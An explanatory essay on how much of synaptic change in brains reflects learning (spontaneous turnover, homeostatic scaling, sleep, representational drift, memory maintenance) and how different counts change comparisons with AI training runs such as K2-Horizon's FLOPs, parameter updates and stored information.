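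The researchers grew rat cortical neurons in dishes and added a fluorescent label to a protein that helps hold receptors in place, so that a brighter spot meant a larger synapse. They imaged the spots every 30 or 60 minutes for two days. Neurons in a dish tend to fire in bursts together, which gives all their synapses a similar history. So in some experiments the researchers grew two groups of neurons on either side of a barrier, with channels just wide enough for axons. They compared synapses formed by axons that crossed the barrier with synapses formed by local axons.

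Over the two days, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size, about as much as synapses grow when researchers deliberately potentiate them.

The size changes of two synapses that shared an axon and a dendrite had an average correlation of 0.34. For synapses with different axons, the lowest average was 0.06. To find out what perfectly matched synapses would have scored, the researchers varied the brightness of the laser so that all the spots seemed to grow and shrink in step. Because of measurement error, the correlation was 0.78 instead of 1. This gives three shares:

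- Activity history: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 = 36%
- Processes that affect the whole neuron or dendrite: 0.06 / 0.78 = 8%
- Spontaneous change at the individual synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 = 56%

Dvorkin and Ziv round these to 40%, 10% and 50%. A correlation can serve as a share because it rises with the variation two synapses have in common. If half of each synapse's variation came from a shared source and half was its own, the correlation would be 0.5.

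The 36% is close to a maximum, because the calculation uses the highest correlation for synapses that share an axon and the lowest for those that don't. The share due to learning must be smaller still, since activity can change a synapse without the animal learning anything, and neurons in a dish produce no behaviour that learning could improve.

A living brain also has signals such as dopamine, which might give activity more control over synapses. Dvorkin and Ziv looked for signs of this in published images of intact mouse cortex. Among 124 pairs of synapses that shared an axon and a dendrite, the correlation between their sizes was 0.23, the same as in neurons grown in dishes.

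This is hard to reconcile with Bartol and colleagues' finding that paired synapses in rat hippocampus were nearly identical. Dvorkin and Ziv cite what appear to be the same 17 pairs, but say that spine volumes within each pair differed by a factor of about two on average. A few very unequal pairs could raise the average even if most pairs were nearly identical. The mouse sample is better evidence because it is seven times larger, though it comes from a different part of the brain.

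### When activity stops

Another approach is to silence neurons and see what still changes. Nagaoka, Takehara and colleagues (2016), in *Abnormal intrinsic dynamics of dendritic spines*, did this in living mice by infusing drugs onto a small area of the visual cortex. The drugs blocked NMDA receptors and calcium channels, and in some mice also blocked spikes. Some mice lived in ordinary cages and others in larger cages with patterned wallpaper.

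*Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) summarises results from mice kept in plain or patterned cages. About 8% of spines turned over every two days in the plain cages, compared with 15% in the patterned ones. With activity blocked, turnover was 7 to 8% in both. Counting all turnover as learning would therefore overestimate learning by a factor of about two in the patterned cages, and would be almost entirely wrong in the plain ones. The additional turnover may have been learning, but the experimenters didn't test what the mice remembered.

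Nagaoka and colleagues also studied mice with a mutation that mimics fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition that often impairs learning. These mice had more spine turnover than normal mice, and blocking activity didn't reduce it. So a brain can have more synaptic change without more learning.

Raman and O'Leary collected several estimates of how much change doesn't depend on activity:

| Tissue and method | Measurement | Share independent of activity |
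|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex of living mice in patterned cages, activity blocked | Spine turnover | About 50% |
| Cultured rat hippocampus, NMDA receptors blocked | Spine turnover | About 67% |
| Cultured rat cortex, spikes blocked | Changes in the ranking of synapses by size | About 75% |
| Cultured rat cortex, pairs sharing an axon | Changes in synapse size | 62 to 64% |

Some of these figures may be too high, because silencing a neuron removes the effects of activity but also triggers homeostatic growth, which adds changes of its own. When Dvorkin and Ziv blocked spikes, the average range of sizes fell from 37% to about 23%, but they couldn't tell how much of the remaining change was homeostatic.

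Some changes can be predicted from a synapse's size, even when nothing is blocked. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* found that large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow, while the overall distribution of sizes stayed the same. A small synapse that grows during a week of training may therefore have grown without the training.

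### What unstable synapses mean for memory

According to the synaptic trace theory, the brain stores long-term memories as changes in its synapses. If so, we would expect those synapses to be about as stable as the memories. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017), in *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections*, concluded that the amount of synaptic change that occurs without learning is a "fundamental challenge" to the theory. They reviewed several models of how memories could survive in such unstable synapses, and did not conclude that the theory is wrong.

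In the lecture *Synaptic Volatility, Inhibitory Plasticity and the Synaptic Trace Theory of Memory*, Mongillo (2023) described measurements of 3,688 spines in six mice. Most of the spines present on the first day had disappeared after 20 days, and 70% of the stable ones had changed in size by at least a factor of two. Spines in the hippocampus may change less. In *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, their ranking by size was moderately consistent over 13 days.

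Like Cook, Trettenbrein argues in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* that this turnover is evidence against storage in synapses. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, reply that memories form in networks of neurons and still rely on modified synapses. The spine measurements make it unlikely that a memory depends on every synapse keeping its exact weight, but they don't rule out that a network preserves the memory while its individual synapses change.

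Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein, in *Inhibitory connectivity defines the realm of excitatory plasticity* (2018), tested part of this idea with a simulated network of 40,000 neurons firing at realistic rates. Altering the excitatory synapses by as much as real spines change barely affected the pattern of activity, while similar alterations to inhibitory synapses changed it a great deal.

For example, suppose two inputs to a neuron have weights of 0.2 and 0.4 millivolts, and each fires once per second. Swapping the weights leaves the total input at 0.6 millivolts per second. If the second input fires 10 times per second instead, the swap reduces the total from 4.2 to 2.4 millivolts per second. In the simulation, excitatory neurons fired about once per second and inhibitory ones about five times, so the same change in weight usually had more effect at an inhibitory synapse.

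If brains work this way, many changes in spines have little effect, and counting them would be a poor way to measure learning. But the connections in the simulation were random, whereas a real memory might depend on a particular set of excitatory synapses. Changing those could matter much more.

### Multiplying every weight by 0.8

Homeostatic scaling is a form of homeostatic plasticity that weakens or strengthens many of a neuron's synapses at once after the neuron has fired much more or less than usual for hours or days. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* describes early experiments by Turrigiano and colleagues in which cultured neurons strengthened their synapses after a drug silenced the neurons, and weakened their synapses after another drug made the neurons overactive.

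Suppose a neuron has three synapses with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 millivolts, and all of its inputs become 25% more active. If it multiplies every weight by 0.8, they become 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The total input returns to what it was, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The weights keep their 5:3:2 ratio, so the neuron still responds most strongly to the same input. Subtracting 0.1 from each weight instead would change the ratio to 4:2:1.

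Kim, Tsien and Alger (2012) explain in *An Improved Test for Detecting Multiplicative Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling* that the brain may store memories in the relative differences between synaptic weights, which homeostasis would preserve if it multiplied every weight by the same factor.

A neuron with 10,000 synapses would undergo 10,000 synaptic changes in this way. A researcher who followed any one synapse would see its weight fall by 20% and stay there, which looks like long-term depression. But every weight is multiplied by the same factor, 0.8, which keeps the neuron responding as before. There is no good case for counting this as 10,000 learning events. The best count is zero, though one could perhaps argue for a single event, since the factor reflects how active the inputs have been.

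In experiments, homeostatic scaling changes synapses by different factors. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* compared synaptic responses from silenced and normal cultures, matching them by rank from smallest to largest. A uniform factor would make the ratio of silenced to normal responses the same for every match, but the ratio rose across at least three quarters of the range, and data from three laboratories showed the same pattern. *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* also found that stronger synapses scale up more. In *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade*, scaling in living animals wasn't proportional either.

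If a 0.2-millivolt synapse grows by 10% and a 0.5-millivolt synapse grows by 40%, the stronger one goes from 2.5 to about 3.2 times as strong as the weaker one. This change widens a difference that learning may have created, and it could alter behaviour, even though its purpose is to restore the neuron's activity.

Homeostatic plasticity may even form memories. Gallinaro, Gašparović and Rotter (2022), in *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks*, simulated neurons that rewired themselves only to keep their firing rates steady. After repeated exposure to patterns, the networks could still recall them from incomplete cues. *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning*, from 2026, reports that synaptic scaling helps make general memories precise. If this happens in real brains, we can't exclude every homeostatic change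 from the count of learning without checking what it does.

### Whether sleep weakens synapses

Something like homeostatic scaling may happen throughout much of the brain every night. *Sleep and protein synthesis-dependent synaptic plasticity* describes Tononi and Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that learning during the day strengthens synapses on balance, and deep sleep weakens them again. Without this weakening, synapses would eventually be unable to grow stronger, and large synapses would take more energy to maintain.

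The best-known evidence is an experiment by de Vivo and colleagues (2017), which their team describes in *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure*. They used electron microscopes to reconstruct 7,149 spines from the motor and sensory cortex of month-old mice. Some mice had slept for about seven hours, some had been awake at night as usual, and some had been kept awake during the day with new objects. The area of contact between axon and spine was about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking. The two groups of waking mice didn't differ, so neither stress nor the time of day can easily explain the result.

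*Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake* reports that small and medium-sized synapses, about 80% of the total, shrank roughly in proportion to their size during sleep, while the largest didn't. If the same share of a human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses shrank every night, there would be 8 × 10¹³ synaptic changes a night. Yang and colleagues' estimate for mice, applied to the same number of synapses, gives 2 × 10¹⁰ new lifelong spines per day of learning. Nightly shrinkage would therefore make up almost all of a count that included both.

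The evidence for the hypothesis has several limitations. The researchers compared different mice, so they didn't observe any synapse shrink, and each group had only four mice. The mice were adolescents, and the images covered one layer in two areas of the cortex. Contact size is also an indirect measure of synaptic strength.

*Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, published in July 2026, reports that spine density fell over the mice's normal sleep period, while a protein in the sending terminals became more abundant. Sleep deprivation had the opposite effects. If the two sides of the synapse change in opposite directions, a smaller spine doesn't necessarily mean a weaker connection. The fall in density also differs from the earlier result that sleep made synapses smaller but not fewer.

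The evidence that synapses in those areas of young mice's cortex are smaller after sleep is fairly strong, but the evidence for a general weakening is less strong. Nagai, de Vivo and colleagues themselves call the weakening "broad but selective" in *Effects of Severe Sleep Disruption on the Synaptic Ultrastructure of Young Mice* (2021).

The selective part might count as learning. Suppose sleep leaves the strongest of our three synapses at 0.5 millivolts and multiplies the others by 0.8. The strongest then supplies 56% of the total instead of 50%, so the neuron responds more selectively than the day before. If the day's experience made that synapse the strongest, sleep has helped turn the experience into a lasting change.

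### Responses that drift

Neurons' responses can also change while an animal's behaviour stays the same, which is called representational drift. *What memory has to balance*, an article from CRM, a mathematics research centre in Barcelona, describes a mouse that hears the same sound all week. The set of neurons in its auditory cortex that responds on Friday differs from the set that responded on Monday.

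Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025) argue in *Statistical learning and representational drift* that the relations between responses stay stable. If two tones evoke similar patterns of activity on Monday, they evoke new patterns on Friday, but the new patterns are still similar to each other. This could be why a mouse still hears the tones as similar.

Eppler, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning*, looked for the cause of representational drift in recordings from mouse auditory cortex. When two neurons responded to the same sounds on one day, their activity also tended to vary together a few days later, even when the sound didn't change, but varying together didn't predict responding to the same sounds later. This suggests that firing together had strengthened the connection between them. The researchers'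 models matched the data only if they included both this kind of learning and random synaptic change.

The study supports the claim that learning is one of two causes of drift and limits the damage from the other. This is weaker than Eppler's statement to CRM that drift "isn't separate from learning, it is learning". In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, mice wore goggles that restricted what they saw to a narrow range of orientations. This biased the direction of the drift but didn't change its amount, so the amount of drift is a poor measure of how much the mice learned.

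Drift is also a poor guide to the number of synaptic changes. The model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) produces drift by varying how easily neurons fire, without changing any synapses. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026), responses may seem to drift because an animal has started to look at things differently. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting neurons in another. So at least some drift depends on a circuit's inputs, not just on unstable synapses.

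### How much correction a memory needs

If random changes continually alter synapses, the brain needs some way to preserve what the animal has learned. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* found that any group of neurons that read the drifting activity with fixed weights would eventually misread it, but that small, continual adjustments to those weights would be enough to compensate. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) describes a model in which such adjustments work even without a reward or an error signal.

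Raman and O'Leary calculated that, to keep a memory as accurate as possible, corrective synaptic change should be at most as large as the random change it counteracts, and often smaller.

They picture the error on a remembered task as the height of a landscape, where each position is one setting of all the synaptic weights. A well-learned memory lies near the bottom of a valley. Random changes tend to push the weights uphill, and corrections bring them down again. In simplified notation, the expected change in error over a short time is:

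ΔF = −g · c + ½ · Q_c · c² + ½ · Q_r · r²

r is the size of the random change and c is the size of the correction. g is how steeply the error falls in the direction of the correction. Q_c and Q_r are the curvatures of the error landscape in the directions of the correction and the random change. The middle term represents overshooting, where a correction that is too large goes past the minimum and the error starts rising again.

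The best size for the correction is g/Q_c, which lowers the error by ½ · Q_c · c². If the memory is neither improving nor getting worse, the random change must raise the error by the same amount, so:

c² / r² = Q_r / Q_c

The correction should therefore be smaller than the random change if the landscape curves more sharply in the direction of the correction. It usually does, because steep directions tend to be sharply curved. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 9 and 1. The curvature along a random direction averages 5. If both weights are equally far from their best values, the curvature along the steepest way down is about 8.9. The best correction is √(5/8.9), or about 0.75, times the size of the random change.

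The result depends on several conditions:

- The animal has already learned the task. While it is still learning, the best corrections are larger.
- The random changes are unrelated to the task, so they are as likely to go in a helpful direction as in a harmful one. They don't have to be noise, and could include homeostatic plasticity.
- The corrections reduce the error on average. If they follow the slope accurately, they should be smaller than the random changes, but if they work by trial and error, the two should be about equal.
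- The error varies smoothly with the weights, and each step is small.

Raman and O'Leary did find an exception. Corrections should be larger than the random changes if they also account for the landscape's curvature and the network still performs badly. But Raman and O'Leary doubt the brain can calculate the curvature, and a network that performs badly hasn't really learned the task.

The result fits the finding that half or more of synaptic change is independent of activity, but the support is modest because "at most equal" is compatible with a wide range of measurements. The comparison also treats all activity-dependent change as correction, and neurons in a dish have no obvious task to remember. Raman and O'Leary acknowledge both problems. If their principle is right, though, an animal that learns nothing new could still need corrections nearly as large as all its random synaptic changes.

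### Whether maintaining a memory is learning

One could exclude these corrections from the count because they add nothing new. Suppose the woman who learned to cycle at seven and can still do it at forty relies on 1,000 synaptic changes, and each needs one correction per month. Over 33 years, that would be 396,000 corrections. If we counted them as learning events, they would make up more than 99% of the events for cycling, even though they all came after she had learned to ride. Ordinary computer memory also has to rewrite its contents many times per second, and this adds no new data.

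But a learning event has to last, and without corrections it might not. Eppler and colleagues proposed in a 2025 review that the brain keeps learning the regularities of its surroundings even when they don't change, and that this repairs the effects of random synaptic change. If so, hearing a familiar song alters synapses by the same mechanism as hearing a new one. Experience causes both changes, and both affect what the person will later recognise.

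The disagreement is over what "alters later behaviour" means. The corrections keep the woman riding as she did last month, so they alter her behaviour only if the comparison is with how she would ride without them.

However, being necessary for memory doesn't make something a learning event, since memories also depend on ion pumps and a blood supply. The best argument for counting corrections as learning events is that they have to be specific, because strengthening the wrong synapses would damage the memory. Scaling every weight by 0.8, by contrast, requires no information about what the synapses store.

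Corrections are therefore closer to learning than other kinds of upkeep are, but adding them to the same total would make the answer depend on how long a person lives after learning something, so it is better to count them separately, as a rate. The number of new learning events would then measure how much the woman learned, and the rate of correction would measure the upkeep needed to retain it.

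Even random synaptic changes might be useful. *Randomly fluctuating neural connections may implement a consolidation mechanism* proposes that they help memories last. In *Stability through plasticity*, a 2025 model, drift helps a network find more robust versions of its memories. But too much instability seems harmful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained Plasticity Disrupts Memory Consolidation in a Mouse Model of Rett Syndrome*, found that the responses of individual hippocampal neurons were unusually unstable from day to day in mice with impaired long-term memory. Random change that helps the brain search for a better memory is part of the effort of learning, but it isn't a learning event.

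### Telling the changes apart

*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes three possible sources of drift: homeostatic turnover, learning new tasks and actively maintaining old ones. It notes that only a few studies have directly tested how learning a new task affects drift. The table shows what we would expect from each kind of synaptic change.

| Kind of change | With activity blocked | Two synapses that share an axon and a dendrite | If researchers could prevent it |
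|---|---|---|---|
| New learning | Stops | Tend to change together | The animal fails to learn the new task |
| Correction | Mostly stops | Tend to change together | Old skills gradually get worse |
| Homeostatic scaling | Increases | Change together, as do the neuron's other synapses | Firing stays too high or too low |
| Spontaneous change | Continues | Change independently | Old skills need less correction |

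A good experiment would follow pairs of synapses in living mice for several weeks. Some mice would learn a new task, some would practise one they already knew, and others would do neither. Comparing the pairs would show how much of the change was spontaneous, as in the dishes. Raman and O'Leary predict that this share will be smaller in a brain that is actively learning.

But new learning and correction would look the same under the microscope, so the researchers would also have to test behaviour. They might use the light-sensitive protein that erased a motor skill in mice. They could train mice on one task until performance was steady, train them on another, and then reverse only the synaptic changes from the second period. If the mice forgot the new task but still performed the old one normally, those changes were probably new learning. If the old skill also got worse, some of the changes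 had been maintaining it.

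## How each count changes the comparison with AI systems

Learning is much easier to isolate in an AI system than in a mouse, because a developer can report how many operations and parameter updates a training run took. But a comparison with the brain can still mislead if it counts signals in one system and something else in the other.

### What to set beside each brain count

The nearest equivalent of a synaptic event in an artificial network is one use of one parameter in a forward pass. Training takes six FLOPs for each such use, so comparing synaptic events with training FLOPs makes the AI system look six times bigger just because of the difference in units.

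Learning events correspond to parameter updates. Developers usually report the number of training steps, and the program adjusts all the parameters at each step, so the number of updates is the number of steps times the number of parameters.

The hidden updating behind learning also has an equivalent in AI training, where the program pools directions of change over each batch. AdamW, a very common training method, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent directions and one of their squared sizes. None of these numbers affects the model's output until the next update, much as an eligibility trace doesn't change a synapse's strength until dopamine arrives.

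Stored information corresponds to what a model can reproduce, such as the facts it can output correctly. The size of the parameter file measures only storage capacity.

### Counting one training run

To work out all of these numbers, we need a model whose developer has published its parameter count, training tokens and batch size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives them for six models from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 379 billion parameters. In most of its layers, a router picks 8 of 192 small networks, or experts, to process each token, so each token uses only about 23.6 billion parameters.

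The main stage of training, pre-training, took 450,000 steps with about 33.6 million tokens in each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all. The arithmetic is then simple:

- Uses of a parameter in forward passes: 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion = 3.6 × 10²³.
- Training FLOPs: six times as many, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- Parameter updates: 379 billion × 450,000 = 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

The last line counts all 379 billion parameters, even though each token uses only 6% of them. Each batch has 33.6 million tokens and an expert receives about 1.4 million of them on average, so practically every parameter gets a training signal at every step.

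These totals leave out the output layer, which would add about 7% to the FLOPs. They also leave out a later training stage with longer texts, which would add about 13% to both FLOPs and updates. Neither omission matters much, because the brain figures are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

Other large open models give similar totals. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. These figures imply 3 × 10²⁴ training FLOPs. A chart of the training run extends to roughly 200,000 steps, which implies about 2 × 10¹⁷ parameter updates. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

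The finished K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or about 6 × 10¹² bits, but it has probably learned much less than that. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of retrievable facts per parameter if each fact appeared often enough in training. At that rate, K2-Horizon could hold about 8 × 10¹¹ bits. This is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, at least for factual knowledge, because most facts appear in real training text less often than the biographies did in the experiment.

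### A lifetime and a training run

The table compares a billion seconds (about 32 years) of a person's life with K2-Horizon's pre-training. It assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The last column divides the model's figure by the brain's.

| What to count | Brain, 10⁹ seconds | K2-Horizon | Model ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events, or forward-pass uses of a parameter | 10²² to 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4 to 40 |
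| All arithmetic, at Carlsmith's median | 10²⁴ FLOPs | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 2 |
| Hidden updates, if synapses need one per spike | 10²² to 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4 to 40 |
| Hidden updates, at davidad's rate | 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 0.004 |
| Lasting changes, if every synapse changes once a day | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.15 |
| Lasting changes, if 4% of spines are replaced every two weeks | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 50 |
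| Storage capacity | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | 6 × 10¹² bits | 0.01 |
| Stored information | 10⁹ to 8 × 10¹¹ bits | Up to 8 × 10¹¹ bits | Up to 800 |

If we count synaptic events, training this model took more computation than a person's brain does in 32 years. By Carlsmith's median estimate, it took about twice as much as the brain does in that time, but his range extends a factor of 100 in each direction, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.02 to about 200.

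Counting lasting changes can reverse the result. If every synapse changes once a day, the person makes seven times as many changes as the model, but if we count only the replacement of spines, the model makes 50 times as many.

The receptor measurements in mice suggest an intermediate count. If spines throughout a human brain changed at that rate for 32 years, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ changes, a little over twice the model's total. If half of those changes were spontaneous, as some drift experiments suggest, the remaining 2 × 10¹⁷ would be about equal to the model's total. This match is too rough to support strong conclusions, but it does show that the claim that the model has "learned more than a person" because it performed more operations depends entirely on which count is used.

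Each parameter in K2-Horizon changes 450,000 times, while a synapse that changed daily would change about 12,000 times. The brain makes up for this in the total number of changes because it has about 260 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

The two information rows also give different comparisons. The brain's capacity is about 80 times the model's, but the model may well contain as much learned information as a person, or far more if Landauer's estimate from memory tests is right. This is possible because people seem to fill very little of their capacity.

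### Parameters that sit idle

Multiplying by all of K2-Horizon's parameters instead of only the active ones would give 3.4 × 10²⁵ training FLOPs, 16 times too many. Only the active parameters count toward arithmetic, though all of them count toward storage and updates. So whether a 379-billion-parameter model is large or fairly modest depends on which of these one is measuring.

Two of the smaller models in *K2-Horizon* are a useful test of which number matters more. The developers trained both on the same 21.9 trillion tokens with the same batch size, but one is dense (it uses all its parameters for every token) and the other is sparse.

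| | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 37 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Training FLOPs | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Parameter updates | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The dense model used seven times as much arithmetic, but by the end of pre-training it led by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. In this case the number of updates, or the total number of parameters, would have predicted performance better than the number of FLOPs. Two design features that the dense model lacked may explain part of the sparse model's success.

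*Kimi K2* reports a similar pattern from smaller experiments. Adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed improved the model's predictions, although the arithmetic per token stayed the same. The benefit was less than proportional to the number of experts. A model with 8 times as many experts as it used at once needed 1.69 times as many FLOPs to reach a given accuracy as a model with 48 times as many.

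This has some bearing on the brain, where nearly all synapses are idle at any moment. Idle synapses add nothing to a count of synaptic events, but having many of them could still help a person learn if brains resemble these models in this respect.

### Synaptic operations in NeuroBench

Engineers who build brain-inspired chips have faced the same ambiguity. NeuroBench, a benchmark for this kind of hardware and software, measures a network's work in synaptic operations and reports both "dense" and "effective" counts. The dense count includes every connection, even when the input or the weight is zero, because a chip that can't skip zeros has to do that work anyway. The effective counts leave out operations where either is zero, and they separate multiply-accumulates, where the input can take many values, from accumulates, where the input is a spike and the chip only has to add.

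Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and so 10,000 connections, and a fifth of the weights are zero. When 10 inputs are active, the dense count is still 10,000, but the effective count is about 800 (10 × 100 × 0.8) if the zero weights are spread evenly. If the inputs are spikes, these operations are all additions, with no multiplications.

A synaptic event in the brain is closest to an effective accumulate, the least demanding operation on NeuroBench's list. The FLOPs reported for a language model are closer to a dense count, at least within the experts the router picks. Comparing the two directly therefore favours the machine. Assuming one spike per second and millisecond steps, the brain's effective count is 10¹⁴ per second and its dense count is 10¹⁷ per second, or 10²⁶ over 32 years. K2-Horizon's 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs would be a small fraction of a lifetime by the dense count, instead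 of several lifetimes by the effective count.

The effective count still seems fairer for brains, but applying it to K2-Horizon as well would not lower the model's figure by much. Its layers use a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero, so there are few zeros to skip after routing.

### Work that leaves nothing behind

Hardware can also do work that the finished model doesn't need, such as repeated forward passes and training that goes wrong. *K2-Horizon* describes sudden jumps in the largest model's error, after which the developers resumed training from a saved version. The program saved a version about every 250 steps, and discarding that many steps throws away about 10²¹ FLOPs and 9 × 10¹³ updates. These belong in a count of everything the hardware did but not in a count of what produced the finished model. The short-lived spines in the motor cortex pose a similar problem, except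 that engineers know the discarded steps had no effect on the final parameters, while nobody knows whether the lost spines had a lasting effect on the brain.

Many of the updates that remain don't last either. At each step, AdamW as used here shrinks the parameters by about one part in 100,000, which keeps them from growing too large. An update loses almost two thirds of its effect after 98,000 steps, and one from the start of pre-training loses about 99% by the end, unless later updates renew it. The shrinking multiplies parameters by the same factor regardless of what they store, much like homeostatic scaling in its simplest form. So the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ updates are closer to synaptic changes in general than to learning events, and the rows on lasting changes in the table above overcount the model's.

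A strict definition of "lasting" would count each parameter at most once, for the difference between its first and last values. The model would then have 3.8 × 10¹¹ changes and the brain up to 10¹⁴, so this would just compare the number of parameters with the number of synapses.

The number of updates also depends on the batch size. The K2-Horizon developers first planned to use batches of 67 million tokens for the largest model, but halved them after tests on small models. Halving the batches lowered the final error on training text by 2.7 to 5.1%. On separate validation text, the effect ranged from 1.1% better to 0.1% worse. With the original batch size, training on the same text would have taken the same number of FLOPs but half as many updates, and the resulting model might have been almost as good. This is a good reason not to use the number of updates to measure how much a model has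 learned, and an advantage of counting FLOPs, despite their other problems.

Later training complicates the count further. The developers trained five copies of the largest model, each on a different kind of task, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and the program strengthens whatever led to success. They then merged the copies into one model in a few minutes. It's unclear whether the merged model's learning includes every update in all five copies or only the net change from the merger. The model also makes many attempts during reinforcement learning, and it generates them with forward passes alone, so the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token doesn't apply to them.

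### What Anthropic's figure adds

The companies that make the most capable models don't publish full details of how they train them. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that this figure includes the training that follows pre-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

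At Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computation, 10²⁶ FLOPs equals 100 lifetimes of 32 years. At the top of his range, it equals one lifetime. If each synaptic event counts as one FLOP, it equals 1,000 to 10,000 lifetimes. These are upper limits for most of the models, because 10²⁶ FLOPs is itself an upper limit for them, and Anthropic said many used considerably less.

We can't convert the compute figure into updates without knowing the batch size and how many parameters were active. K2-Horizon used about 12.5 million FLOPs per update. At the same ratio, a model that used 10²⁶ FLOPs would make 8 × 10¹⁸ updates, about seven times as many as a brain whose synapses all change daily. If its batches were ten times larger, it would make slightly fewer updates than that brain. K2-Horizon made fewer updates than the once-a-day estimate for the brain, but the largest models may not have.

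Even the amount of work in one "operation" varies. Nesov points out in a reply that earlier estimates of training compute depended on whether a company used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, since chips can do several times as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is fairly close to a measure of stored information about language, but it is a poor guide to ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Later training had made the models better at using the information they had stored.

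### The lifetime anchor

The most influential forecast based on a brain count was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when companies would be able to afford to train AI that could transform the economy, and considered several reference points, or anchors. Under the lifetime anchor, training such a system would take about as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOPs.

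Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in the forecast, which looks wise now. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the time of the report. In 2024, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times as many FLOPs as the anchor, but the model could not do most of what an adult can do, so matching a lifetime of operations was not enough with the methods of the time.

But the lifetime anchor would be different if Cotra had counted something else. With one FLOP per synaptic event, it would be 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs, which GPT-3 exceeded. At davidad's rate, it would be 10²⁶, the limit that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. If each neuron needs the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, it would be 2 × 10³⁰, far beyond any of these models. Depending on the count, someone who believes in the lifetime anchor could therefore take today's models as evidence that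 it has failed, or conclude that nobody has tested it yet.

### Training compared with use

The comparison so far has been with training, but when a model is in use, its operation count is lower than the brain's. K2-Horizon needs about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to process a token, so writing 10 tokens per second takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain is about 2,000 times higher. Training took so much more computation only because the model processed an enormous amount of text, mostly in parallel, which would have taken 48,000 years at 10 tokens per second.

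The gap is even wider if we count learning events, because ordinary use doesn't update a model's parameters. If a user gives the model a long report, it can draw on the report for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters stay the same. A person who read the report would probably have some lasting synaptic changes.

Estimates of the world's total AI capacity depend on the same choice. Sharma (2026) estimated in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that the world's machine-learning hardware could perform 1.8 to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2024. Sharma divides this by 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain to get very roughly 100,000 to 10 million "brain-equivalents", and warns that the range depends on which neural events one counts. With one FLOP per synaptic event and 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second, the same hardware would equal 18 million to 1.1 billion brains.

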